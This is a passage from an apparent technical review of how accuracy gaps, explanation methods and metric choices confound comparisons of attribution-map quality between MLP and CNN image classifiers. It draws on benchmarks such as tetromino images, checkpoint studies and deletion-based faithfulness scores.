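| Moved shapes, white noise | 0.575 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 11.1 |
| Multiplicative, white noise | 0.64 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 14.2 |

Six of the twelve pairs are within half a point of each other, and five are more than 7 points apart. (The averages come without a spread across the five trainings, so even the close pairs can't be put through a formal equivalence test.)

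Clark and colleagues score only test images that every model classified correctly, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in images, as it could in the climate study.

It doesn't make the networks equally good on those images, though. With two classes, a guess is right half the time. Suppose the MLP on moved shapes and white noise recognises some shapes with certainty and guesses the rest. To reach 88.9 per cent accuracy, it would have to recognise 77.8 per cent of the images and guess correctly on another 11.1 per cent, so one in eight of its correct answers would be luck. The CNN, at 100 per cent, has no lucky answers. If both networks had an IMA of 0.6 on images they recognised, and guesses scored 0.016, the MLP would average 0.53. The CNN would then lead by 0.07 even if architecture had no direct effect. Requiring several MLPs to be right on the same image would remove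 some, but not all, of the lucky guesses.

### The architecture results on the close pairs

Clark and colleagues report that the three models' explanations score about equally in most cases on the linear task. The CNN's explanations score best on moved shapes, which they attribute to its ability to recognise a shape wherever it appears. The MLP does relatively better on the multiplicative and XOR tasks, where the positions are fixed. The CNN also does well on photographs. They present the scores as boxplots and give few numbers in the text, so the direction of these differences is easier to check than their size.

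The CNN's success on moved shapes is the most striking result, but also the one that the accuracy gap could have affected most. In many of the experiments, IMA was at or below 0.5 for every method. Clark and colleagues name four exceptions with averages above 0.8, all for the CNN on moved shapes. Three are on white noise, where the CNN is 11.1 percentage points more accurate than the MLP. These used LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. The fourth used LRP on photographs, where the CNN is 7.9 points more accurate.

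On correlated noise, the only background on which the two networks are close on this task, none of the averages is above 0.8. A Laplace filter, which marks edges without using either network, scored higher than every explanation method applied to the MLP and nearly every one applied to the CNN. The CNN's advantage for a few methods, which Clark and colleagues describe on IMA, may well hold on this background too, but it would be a much weaker result because most of the maps being compared score lower than the filter.

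The MLP's relative advantage on XOR is better supported, because the two networks' accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other on all three backgrounds. However, the list of methods differs between the networks. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and Deep Taylor Decomposition needed a second software library, in which the CNNs had trouble learning the XOR task, so Clark and colleagues leave out the CNN's XOR results for these methods. PatternAttribution had the best IMA of all methods for the MLP on XOR with white noise. Comparing each network's best method would therefore be unfair to the CNN, just as it would be unfair to the MLP in the climate study.

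The evidence from the multiplicative task is harder to interpret. On white and correlated noise, the MLP was 14.2 and 9.3 points less accurate than the CNN, so its better explanations can't be the result of higher accuracy. They could still result from lower accuracy, as in the two-pixel example, where the weaker model scored higher because it ignored the suppressor. Only on the photographs did the two models have nearly the same accuracy, at 91.2 and 91.3 per cent. But the two general findings favour different models there, since the MLP does relatively better on the multiplicative task and the CNN does well on photographs.

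On the linear task, the MLP's and CNN's explanation scores remain similar with correlated noise, where the models' accuracies are 100.0 and 99.9 per cent. On photographs, the CNN was 7.7 points more accurate, so if its explanations still scored about the same as the MLP's, either accuracy had little effect on the scores or some other difference cancelled out its effect.

Clark and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that models which solve a task equally well can produce very different explanations. They use the MLP and the CNN on moved shapes as an example, but two of those three pairs differ greatly in accuracy, so XOR is a better example. The conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is weaker than twelve comparisons would suggest, and it comes from one MLP design and one CNN design, a limit they acknowledge.

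Their main finding, that explanations score lower on correlated noise than on white noise, comes from comparing each network with itself. The drop was largest for IMA on moved shapes. The CNN's accuracy was 100 per cent on both backgrounds, so accuracy doesn't explain its drop. But $\alpha$ also fell from 0.575 to 0.375, so part of the drop could come from fainter shapes rather than suppressors. XOR allows a cleaner test because $\alpha$ is 0.1 on both backgrounds and both networks have almost perfect accuracy.

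### Thresholds, ceilings and signal strength

A threshold of 80 per cent rules out networks that have learned nothing, but it allows accuracy gaps of up to 20 points between those that pass. That is a large gap on a two-class task, where guessing already gives 50 per cent. The two models in the suppressor example, at 84 and 95 per cent, would both pass and count as comparable, although only one uses the suppressor.

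Close accuracies near 100 per cent are only partly reassuring. Each test set has 2,000 images, so 99.9 per cent means two errors and 100.0 per cent means none. Suppose one network's class score is on average 3 standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary and another's is 6. The first is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the second practically always, so their accuracies look the same even though the second has twice the margin. That difference could affect the maps, and it would show up in the loss or on images with a fainter shape. Five of the six close pairs are above 99 per cent. The sixth, from the multiplicative task on photographs, is the only match not helped by a ceiling effect.

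Tuning $\alpha$ until the networks pass the threshold causes a different problem, because the MLP has difficulty with moved shapes and Clark and colleagues had to make them very visible. They scaled the shapes and backgrounds to the same total strength over the whole dataset, so a small shape concentrates that strength in few pixels. On white noise, a shape pixel is about eleven times as strong as a typical background pixel in the moved-shape task, ignoring the blur, and about an eighth as strong in the linear task.

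An explanation method can find the right pixels more easily when they are the brightest in the image. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input will put much of its importance on bright pixels even if the gradient is noisy. Clark and colleagues advise taking the moved-shape results "with a pinch of salt" for this reason. *Feature salience* (2026), which tests explanations on images with watermarks and altered lightness, concludes that explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is. The high CNN scores on moved shapes therefore have at least three possible sources: the architecture, the accuracy gap and the visibility of the shapes.

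Clark and colleagues mention fixing $\alpha$ for all tasks as an alternative. That would make the tasks more comparable but leave the accuracy gaps between networks. To match accuracies, a researcher could search Clark and colleagues' training runs at 20 signal strengths for a value of $\alpha$ at which the MLP and the CNN perform equally well and below the ceiling. If there is no such value, giving the CNN fainter shapes would equalise the accuracies, but the two networks would then get different images.

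### When a network uses only part of the mask

The mask contains every informative pixel, but a network may need only some of them. In the linear task, a network can check the top left corner for a T and ignore the L. Clark and colleagues consider this a valid solution and say that an explanation limited to the pixels the network uses should count as correct. They added IMA to the benchmark partly for this reason. A map with all its importance on the T has an IMA of 1.

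EMD penalises this kind of explanation more. It spreads the importance over the whole mask, so half of the importance has to move from the T to the L. If the centres of the two shapes are 40 pixels apart, the average distance moved is at least 0.5 × 40 = 20 pixels. The greatest possible distance in the image is 89 pixels, so the score is at most 0.78. A random map averages about 0.875, so a perfectly correct explanation could score lower than a random one. Clark and colleagues found that EMD penalises omissions less than counting how many of the top-ranked pixels fall in the mask, but the penalty may still be too large when the omitted pixels are far from the rest.

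If the MLP and the CNN use different parts of the mask, their EMD scores can differ even when both explanations are correct. Accuracy may also play a part, because a network that uses the whole shape averages out more of the noise and can be more accurate than one that relies on a corner of it. IMA is the safer score for comparing architectures on the linear and multiplicative tasks. The problem is smaller on XOR because a network must use both shapes, although it may still use only part of each.

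### Later benchmarks with both architectures

Gjølbye and colleagues used the XAI-TRIS images to test PatternLocal, a method for reducing false positives on suppressors. It starts with a linear approximation of the network around one image, such as the one produced by LIME, a method that perturbs the image and fits a linear model to the network's responses. PatternLocal then calculates this linear model's output $\tilde{y}$ for similar training images and asks how strongly each pixel varies with it:

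$$\Phi_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y})+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. In the first two-pixel example, $\tilde{y}=x_1-x_2=s$. The second pixel contains only background and doesn't vary with $s$, so its importance is zero.

The correction depends on the model having removed the background successfully. For the two models with a background correlation of 0.8, setting $\lambda$ to zero and using all the data instead of a neighbourhood gives these scores:

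| Model | Accuracy | IMA of the gradient | IMA after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses pixel 1 only | 84% | 1 | 0.71 |
| Uses both pixels | 95% | 0.56 | 1 |

The corrected map assigns importance to pixel 2 even for the model that ignores it, because that model's output still contains background and pixel 2 varies with that background. The less accurate model scores higher than the more accurate one with gradient maps, but lower with corrected maps. Changing the explanation method could therefore reverse the result of a comparison between two networks with unequal accuracy.

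In Gjølbye and colleagues' experiments with an MLP, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR and on moved shapes with white noise. On moved shapes with correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge detectors. They tested a CNN in an additional experiment with 8 × 8 images and on brain scans with artificial lesions, but reported no MLP results for the scans. On the scans, PatternLocal had a worse earth mover's distance than Integrated Gradients when the whole map was counted (0.166 against 0.101, where lower is better), but a better one when only importance above 0.9 was counted (0.102 against 0.166).

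Gjølbye and colleagues raised the accuracy threshold to 90 per cent, which halves the largest possible gap to 10 points, but they don't report the accuracy of each network. They also tuned the settings of several explanation methods, including PatternLocal, separately for each trained network to bring the maps close to the masks. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but when comparing architectures, a method's settings may differ between the MLP and the CNN.

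Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues used the 80 per cent threshold again in 2026 and state that it gives their models "comparative performance". They scored the linear model, the MLP and the CNN on 8 × 8 versions of the four tasks after whitening, which transforms the images to reduce the correlations between pixels. On average across tasks, models and explanation methods, the three best of five techniques brought the scores on correlated noise nearly back to the level of white noise. Partial regression, which subtracts from each pixel what can be predicted from the others, was among the weakest, although it was the only technique that completely removed the suppressor in the two-pixel problem.

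The improvement from whitening varied considerably between architectures. However, each whitening technique requires training new models, which only have to reach 80 per cent accuracy. If whitening helped the MLP learn a task more than it helped the CNN, the MLP's explanation scores could change more for that reason alone.

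## Experiments that vary accuracy within one architecture

The comparisons on climate maps and tetrominoes left accuracy gaps of up to 14 points, and neither study estimated the slopes needed to judge how those gaps affected the explanation scores. Estimating a slope requires a set of networks that share an architecture but differ in accuracy. Researchers can produce such a set by saving copies of one network during training, changing training settings such as the learning rate, or using fewer training images. Each of these methods also changes something besides accuracy.

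### Ninety checkpoints of three CNNs

Göller and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. They took ten subsets of ImageNet, each with 80 classes of photographs, and trained three CNN designs from scratch on each subset for 200 passes through the data (epochs). VGG16 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, ResNet50 adds connections that skip layers, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer design that borrows from vision transformers. They then picked three subsets on which accuracy covered a wide range, and ten checkpoints for each design on each subset. The resulting 90 networks had accuracies from 10 to 80 per cent. Random guessing would give 1.25 per cent.

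They explained every network with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization). CRAFT describes a prediction in terms of concepts, such as fur or wheels, instead of single pixels. It cuts the CNN after its last convolutional layer and collects that layer's outputs for many pieces of images in a table $A$, with one row per piece and one column per filter. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product is close to the original:

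$$A\approx UW .$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept (a mix of filters), and each row of $U$ gives the strength of each concept in one piece of an image. CRAFT can split a concept into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation. To measure a concept's importance, it randomly varies the strengths of all the concepts and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the class score comes from that concept (its Sobol index). Each concept also has a heatmap on the image, and a weighted sum of these heatmaps gives a single attribution map.

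The table shows how the scores changed as accuracy rose.

| Metric and method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation, both methods | No consistent trend | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| Faithfulness by removing concepts, CRAFT | Low, no clear change | Better | Better |
| Randomisation, Grad-CAM | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |
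| Randomisation (smoothed version), CRAFT | No clear trend | Worse | Worse |
| Sensitivity to small input changes, Grad-CAM | Much worse | Much worse | Slightly worse, late in training |
| Sensitivity to small input changes, CRAFT | Almost constant | No clear trend | Worse |
| Sparseness, Grad-CAM | Much sparser | Somewhat sparser | No clear trend |
| Complexity, CRAFT | High, almost constant | High, almost constant | High, almost constant |

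With Grad-CAM, VGG16's sensitivity changes strongly with accuracy, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's hardly changes. With CRAFT, ConvNeXt-Tiny has the strongest trend and VGG16's is flat. The slope with accuracy therefore depends on the combination of architecture, explanation method and metric, and a slope measured on VGG16 with Grad-CAM would be wrong even for another CNN.

The metrics themselves may produce some of the trends. Göller and colleagues measured CRAFT's faithfulness partly by removing the important concepts, retraining the network and recording its performance. A more accurate network has more accuracy to lose, just as a more confident one has more confidence to lose in other deletion tests, so the score can rise even if the explanations don't improve. They also averaged scores over the test images, and a network with 10 per cent accuracy misclassifies nine in ten of these. As accuracy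 rises, the average includes more correct predictions, which could also produce a trend. The near-zero randomisation scores for Grad-CAM are little evidence for or against an effect of accuracy, because Göller and colleagues conclude that these metrics don't suit the method.

The 90 networks also provide less evidence than 90 separately trained networks would, because they come from nine training runs, one for each design and subset. The ten checkpoints from each run share their initial weights and training images. If one run drifted towards unstable maps by chance, all its later checkpoints would be affected.

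### Where the summary and the detailed results disagree

Göller and colleagues' detailed results for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny support only an improvement in faithfulness as training progresses, and only for CRAFT. Their abstract reports "improved Faithfulness and lower Sensitivity" for both designs, but sensitivity rose with accuracy for ResNet50 under Grad-CAM and for ConvNeXt-Tiny under CRAFT. Their list of findings adds that the randomisation score improves and the explanations become less simple. However, the randomisation score got worse for both designs under CRAFT, and ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps became sparser, which makes them simpler.

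The error most likely comes from confusing a comparison of architectures with a comparison of training. ConvNeXt-Tiny's Grad-CAM maps were the least sensitive of the three architectures, so "lower sensitivity" correctly describes a difference between architectures, but not the effect of training. Even the claim about architectures is wrong for CRAFT, where VGG16 had the lowest sensitivity. The detailed results are more reliable because they describe the plotted scores for each metric.

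The disagreement affects how a researcher should adjust a comparison for accuracy. Suppose a robustness score falls by 0.005 for each added point of accuracy, and the CNN is 4 points more accurate than the MLP. Accuracy then lowers the CNN's score by 0.02, so the adjustment should add 0.02 back. A researcher who believed the abstract would subtract 0.02 instead, leaving the CNN's adjusted score 0.04 too low.

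### Half-trained and finished networks at the same accuracy

Two CNNs with the same 50 per cent accuracy can get different explanation scores if one was stopped early and the other was trained to the end on too few images. The network stopped early has usually learned only the more obvious patterns, is about as accurate on its training images as on new ones, and gives moderate probabilities. The fully trained network has often memorised its training images and can be very confident even when it is wrong.

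Accuracy usually rises with training time within a single run, so a line fitted to explanation score against accuracy across checkpoints can't separate their effects. Suppose accuracy has no effect on the score, but the score falls by 0.001 with every epoch, and the network takes two epochs to gain a point of accuracy. The fitted line will have a slope of −0.002 per point. Using that slope to adjust for a 4-point accuracy gap between two finished networks would introduce an error of 0.008.

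Maps keep changing even when accuracy barely changes. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained CNNs to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps at epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. For each image, they marked the pixels whose importance exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided the number marked in both epochs by the number marked in at least one.

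| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Which network's maps changed least depends on whether they were made with LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++, both variants of Grad-CAM. The predictions stayed correct, so corrected errors can't explain the changes in the maps. The changes could instead come from the rise in AUC, from about 0.97 to above 0.99, or from the training schedule, in which Elangovan and Ting kept most of each network frozen until epoch 10 and then unfroze more layers. The overlap also measures only how much a map changed, not whether it improved.

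In text classifiers too, explanations and accuracy can change at different times. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs and measured how much the ranking of important words changed from one epoch to the next. The changes became small while accuracy was still rising slightly, for example from 90.2 to 91.2 per cent. In another experiment, Dhayalkar inserted a word that revealed the label into most of the training examples. That word's share of importance peaked around the third epoch, although accuracy on clean examples stayed high throughout.

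Dhayalkar reports that the explanations stabilised at epoch 3 in every run, but this result is weaker than it looks, because the stability rule chooses epoch 3 whenever the changes between epochs shrink steadily, however large they still are. The rule averages the change at an epoch with the change at the next, and counts the epoch as stable if that average is at or below the run's median change. Five epochs give four changes, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If these shrink steadily, their median is $(D_3+D_4)/2$, which is also the average for epoch 3.

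*Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, by Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues, tracked Grad-CAM and LRP maps for image classifiers through training. According to Göller and colleagues' summary, the explanations were highly unstable early on and settled later than accuracy did. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for a forecasting network trained from ten seeds. The similarity between successive checkpoints' average explanations varied more around epochs 10 to 40 than after epoch 50. A slope taken from early checkpoints is therefore especially unlikely to apply to fully trained networks.

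### Changing the training settings

Karimi and colleagues analysed 30,000 CNNs for each dataset, and avoided much of this problem because each network was trained until it converged or reached 86 epochs. Each network has three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters, but the settings were drawn at random, including the optimiser, initial weights, activation function, learning rate and share of the data used for training. The researchers treat each setting like a drug in a medical trial, and ask how much changing it alters the prediction and the explanation for the same image.

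Subtracting one map from another pixel by pixel would say little, so they use a kernel, a function that measures similarity. For two explanations $E_h$ and $E_{h'}$ under settings $h$ and $h'$, the effect is

$$k(E_h,E_h)-2k(E_h,E_{h'})+k(E_{h'},E_{h'}),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}.$$

The result is 0 if the explanations are identical and approaches 2 if they are very different. The same formula applied to the predictions gives the effect on the prediction. If explanations depended only on predictions, the two effects would be large for the same settings and images. Karimi and colleagues used a copy of the prediction as an ideal "explanation", for which the correlation between the two effects is 1 by definition. For gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, the correlation was at most about 0.5.

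Karimi and colleagues calculated the correlations separately in eight accuracy groups. For gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher among more accurate networks but fell among the top 1 per cent. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the settings influenced the map mostly in ways that did not go through the prediction. They find the wider gap from the ideal among accurate networks worrying because people are most likely to deploy those networks.

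Part of the widening may be a statistical effect. Accurate networks make nearly the same predictions, so changing a setting hardly alters those predictions, as Karimi and colleagues also observe. When one of two quantities barely varies, its correlation with the other tends to fall, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. This problem doesn't show up with the ideal explanation, because a quantity always correlates perfectly with itself.

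The range of accuracies is also unusual. On CIFAR-10, the least accurate fifth of the networks scored between 5 and 15 per cent, where guessing gives 10, and the top 1 per cent scored only 50 to 57. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a fifth of the networks scored between 19.5 and 19.6 per cent. The most common digit makes up the same share of the test images, so these networks probably give almost every image the same answer. Comparing them with the best networks shows what happens when training fails, whereas an MLP at 67 per cent and a CNN at 71 have both learned the task.

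Karimi and colleagues don't measure how an explanation score changes with accuracy, but their results show a risk in estimating that slope. If a researcher lowers accuracy by switching to a worse optimiser, the optimiser can alter the maps directly, and the slope will include that effect.

### Agreement with the data

Other studies vary accuracy and report whether explanations get better, but "better" has several meanings. Wang and colleagues, whose SHAP results gave the slope of 2.1 mentioned earlier, considered an explanation better if it more closely matched the true relationships in the data. They simulated 81 tabular datasets of 5,000 examples each, varying the number of features, the correlations between them and the complexity of the true relationship. For each dataset, they adjusted the models' settings and the amount of training data until they had three models in each of four accuracy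 bands between 70 and 90 per cent.

Their direction score tests whether an explanation has the right sign. They raise or lower one feature, note whether its SHAP value goes up or down, and check whether the true outcome moves the same way. The score is the share of cases in which the two agree. On average, it rose by about 0.31 from the lowest accuracy band to the highest. They also tested LIME and compared the ranking of features by importance with the true ranking, but accuracy had its clearest effect on SHAP's direction score.

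One would expect a positive slope here even from a perfect explanation method. If a weak model has learned that a higher price increases sales when it reduces them, a correct explanation of the model will show the wrong sign for the effect of price. Wang and colleagues call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for agreement with the data. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across models of nearly equal accuracy.

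Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ran a similar test on images with a single architecture, the CNN ResNet-34. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random and altered the images of one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. The birds themselves carried no information about the label, so a network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration. For 100 networks, they tracked the share of importance inside the altered region during training, which is the same calculation as the importance mass accuracy in the tetromino benchmark.

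The share should rise with accuracy, because the network relies more and more on the alteration. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations, which included gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, the trend was mild or noisy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these methods fail to detect a real change in the network. A flat slope can mean that accuracy makes no difference to how the network makes its predictions, or that the explanation method is too poor to detect the difference. In the second case, the scores may need little adjustment for accuracy, but they are also a doubtful basis for comparing architectures.

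### Agreement with the model

Faithfulness scores measure whether an explanation matches the model, even when the model is wrong, and their trends are less consistent. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on 32 datasets. They explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. They grouped the scores by the models' F1-scores, in 5-point steps from 50 to 100, and separated examples that all the models got right from those they all got wrong.

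They conclude that predictive performance is not the main driver of explanation quality and that the complexity of the dataset matters more. Their averages change with performance, but not in one direction. For Kernel SHAP on correctly predicted examples, two metrics meant to measure faithfulness gave opposite results. Faithfulness Estimate, where higher is better, worsened from 0.57 in the lowest-performing group to 0.28 in the highest, while Selectivity, where lower is better, improved from 0.63 to 0.29.

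The groups contain different datasets as well as different models, which makes either trend hard to interpret. For example, complexity rose in the high-performance groups, but Pereira and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features. On incorrectly predicted examples in the top group, Kernel SHAP's average complexity was 5.2. The maximum complexity for a dataset with $d$ features is $\ln d$, which is about 5.0 for 150 features. Only one dataset had more than 150 features, and it had 1,776, so it probably accounts for much of the top group's average.

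Mixing datasets can even reverse the slope between F1-score and faithfulness. Suppose that on an easy-to-explain dataset, models with F1-scores of 0.60 and 0.70 have faithfulness scores of 0.50 and 0.55. On a harder-to-explain one, models with F1-scores of 0.85 and 0.95 have faithfulness scores of 0.30 and 0.35. Within each dataset, the model with the higher F1-score has more faithful explanations, but a line fitted to all four points slopes downwards. Pereira and colleagues' conclusion is sound as a description of variation across datasets, but it doesn't establish that accuracy differences can be ignored when comparing an MLP and a CNN trained on the same images.

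### Stability

A stable explanation can be one that changes little when the image changes slightly, or one that changes little when the model is retrained. Accuracy can affect these two kinds of stability in opposite ways. As the CNNs in the checkpoint study improved, their explanations mostly became less robust to image changes or showed no clear trend. In an early experiment, Liu and Udell found that explanations became more consistent across retrained models as accuracy increased.

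Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by training on smaller samples from 25 real tabular datasets, with 200 repetitions for each. They compared how the retrained models ranked the features and calculated how often a model's top three features matched the most common top three. Both measures were better in the high-accuracy group than in the low-accuracy group. They call the second measure "trueness" because it is an upper bound on the chance of finding the true ranking. But a method that always produced the same wrong ranking would get a perfect score, so trueness also measures consistency.

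Sample size, rather than accuracy, could explain part of the improvement. Two random samples of 50 people differ more than two samples of 5,000, so models trained on them will also differ more. The experiment dates from 2020 and did not include neural networks, so its numbers have little relevance to an MLP or a CNN. Its method is still useful because reducing the training data lowers accuracy while allowing every network to finish training.

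### Slopes for an MLP and a CNN

None of these studies provides a slope that could be used to adjust the scores of an MLP and a CNN. The only slope reported, 2.1 from Wang and colleagues, describes agreement with simulated tabular data. Göller and colleagues describe trends on real photographs but give no coefficients. Grad-CAM, which CRAFT also builds on, can't be applied to an MLP. Zhou and colleagues plot their curves only for a CNN. The studies do support the earlier warning that the more accurate network doesn't always have the advantage.

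The collection of CNNs that Karimi and colleagues used could supply the CNN half of the comparison. Researchers could calculate the five explanation scores for the networks that have clearly learned their task, then fit a slope for each score against accuracy, adjusting for the training settings. The slopes would apply to one small CNN design, and the comparison would still need a matching collection of MLPs.

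A direct experiment would train both architectures on the same images, using three training-set sizes chosen to give accuracies near 62, 67 and 72 per cent. The researcher would train every network to completion and score them all with the same explanation method and metric, on images that they all classify correctly. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds, ten networks at each size would estimate one architecture's slope of score against accuracy with a standard error of about 0.0018 per percentage point. Over a 4-point accuracy gap, the standard error would be about 0.007, which is small next to a score difference of 0.07.

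The number of training images might affect the maps apart from its effect on accuracy. To check, the researcher could keep the full training set and lower accuracy another way, for example by mislabeling some images. If the two slopes differ substantially, accuracy alone does not determine the adjustment, and the researcher should report the adjusted difference between the architectures as a range.

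## Whether a score means the same thing on two networks

Matching the accuracy of an MLP and a CNN does not ensure that equally good explanations get equal scores. The explanation method may suit one network better, or the metric may respond to something besides the explanation, such as the network's confidence.

### Methods that run on only one network

Grad-CAM needs a CNN's grids of outputs, so a comparison that uses the same methods on an MLP and a CNN has to leave it out. Leaving it out affects the result, because Grad-CAM is one of the better methods for CNNs. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) scored nine attribution methods on 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM and RISE were consistently among the three best. RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those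 that leave the network confident. In one test, Grad-CAM's maps located the main object in about 62 per cent of images, compared with 47 per cent for the plain gradient.

Using only methods that work on both networks may understate how well the CNN can be explained, because a method outside that list may explain it better. Someone choosing which network to deploy would want to compare the best explanation of each. A claim about architecture requires the same method on both, because the choice of method can affect the score more than the choice of network.

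In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained two CNNs and two transformers to recognise nine patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They paired each network with the explanation method they considered most natural for it. They used Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights through all the layers, for the plain vision transformer (ViT-Tiny). They used Grad-CAM for the CNNs and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a grid of features as a CNN does. Their main score is Deletion AUC, the average probability of the predicted class as the most important pixels are removed, so lower is better. ViT-Tiny scored 0.211, and the other three scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

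Applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny raised its score to 0.492, in the same range as the others. With RISE on all four networks, the scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.130. Most of the apparent difference between the networks therefore came from the difference in methods. However, using the same method doesn't always produce similar scores. On photographs of manufactured objects, the RISE scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938. A network's natural method isn't always a good one either. On the wafer maps, Grad-CAM did about as well on the two CNNs as deleting pixels in random order.

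Even a method that runs on both networks may need different settings on each. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied Grad-CAM to a CNN and seven transformers. On one transformer they had to use a different layer, because the usual one receives no gradient. When they repeated the test on 100 images with their own code, the method's sensitivity to small input changes on that network fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They attribute the drop to the software and the choice of layer. The gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad don't require choosing a layer, so they are safer for comparing an MLP with a CNN than LRP, whose composite rule differed between the climate networks.

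### Confidence and deletion scores

Logits are the raw outputs that a network turns into probabilities. With two classes, a network needs only one logit $z$, which gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose an image has a logit of 2, and deleting one feature lowers it to 1. The probability falls from 0.881 to 0.731, a drop of 0.150. A second network is identical except that it doubles every logit. The same deletion lowers its logit from 4 to 2 and its probability from 0.982 to 0.881, a drop of 0.101.

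Doubling a logit never changes its sign, so the two networks make the same decision on every image and have the same accuracy. They also rely on the same features in the same proportions, yet the second network's explanation appears about a third less faithful. At most one of the two networks can be well calibrated, and their accuracy can't be used to tell which.

The direction of the bias depends on the details of the score. Suppose deleting a second feature brings both logits to 0:

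| | Original network | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the intact image | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| After one deletion | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| After two deletions | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average drop (higher is better) | 0.265 | 0.292 |
| Average remaining probability (lower is better) | 0.616 | 0.690 |

The same deletions can favour either network, depending on the score. The doubled network has the better explanation by the average drop (AOPC, the score that Edin and colleagues analyse), but the original does by the average remaining probability, which is essentially Deletion AUC.

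Real networks show the same effect. Across their CNNs, Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between average confidence and average Deletion score, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. Across individual images, the correlation was 0.78. Adversarially trained networks, which are less confident than normally trained ones, always did better on Deletion. The normally trained networks always did better on Insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. For one photograph of a pay phone, the maps from one network of each kind looked much alike, yet one map scored better on Deletion and the other on Insertion.

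Matching accuracy would not have removed this difference. In the same study, a normally trained AlexNet classified 56.6 per cent of images correctly and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 56.3 per cent correctly, but average confidence was 0.79 for the AlexNet and 0.56 for the ResNet-50. The researchers measured confidence on images that both versions of an architecture classified correctly, so the two confidence figures come from somewhat different images. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Deletion and Insertion to compare models whose confidence differs in this way.

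ROAD doesn't have this particular problem, because Rong and colleagues treat the classifier as a function that returns only a label, and ROAD counts how often that label stays the same after deletion. Doubling the logits leaves the label unchanged on both intact and altered images, so the two networks have identical ROAD curves. ROAD still depends on how far the predicted class leads the others relative to the effect of each deletion, but multiplying the logits by a constant scales both equally.

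Edin and colleagues keep the probabilities but rescale the score for each network and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the scores of the worst and best possible orders of deletion. Their two linear models had perfect explanations that scored 0.75 and 0.90. The possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so both explanations now score 1. The limits also depend on how a model combines its inputs. If a model needs only one of two features, deleting the first changes nothing, whereas if it needs both, deleting either removes their whole contribution. In one example with four inputs, the best possible score was 0.6 for a model of the first type and 0.925 for one of the second. On language models, the rescaling changed which models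 appeared most faithful, and Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that compared models without it.

The computation needed to find the limits is a serious obstacle for images. An exact search tries all $N!$ orders in which $N$ features can be deleted. Edin and colleagues' faster search keeps only the most promising orders at each step, but it would still need hundreds of millions of network runs for one climate map of 13,680 points. If the researcher divides the map into 16 patches and deletes whole patches, the faster search needs fewer than a thousand runs for each limit.

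### What replaces a deleted pixel

Deleting pixels also produces images unlike any in the training set, so a change in output may mean that the pixels mattered or that the network responded to the gap. The two architectures can respond to the same gap differently. On an evenly bright image, the small filter from the nine-pixel example, with weights of −1 on the left and +1 on the right, outputs zero everywhere. Setting the middle column to zero makes the filter output 2 just right of the gap, as it would at a real edge. In an MLP, the same deletion removes three terms from the sum in every first-layer unit. The result may also be unusual, but it doesn't resemble a feature that the network has learned to detect everywhere in the image.

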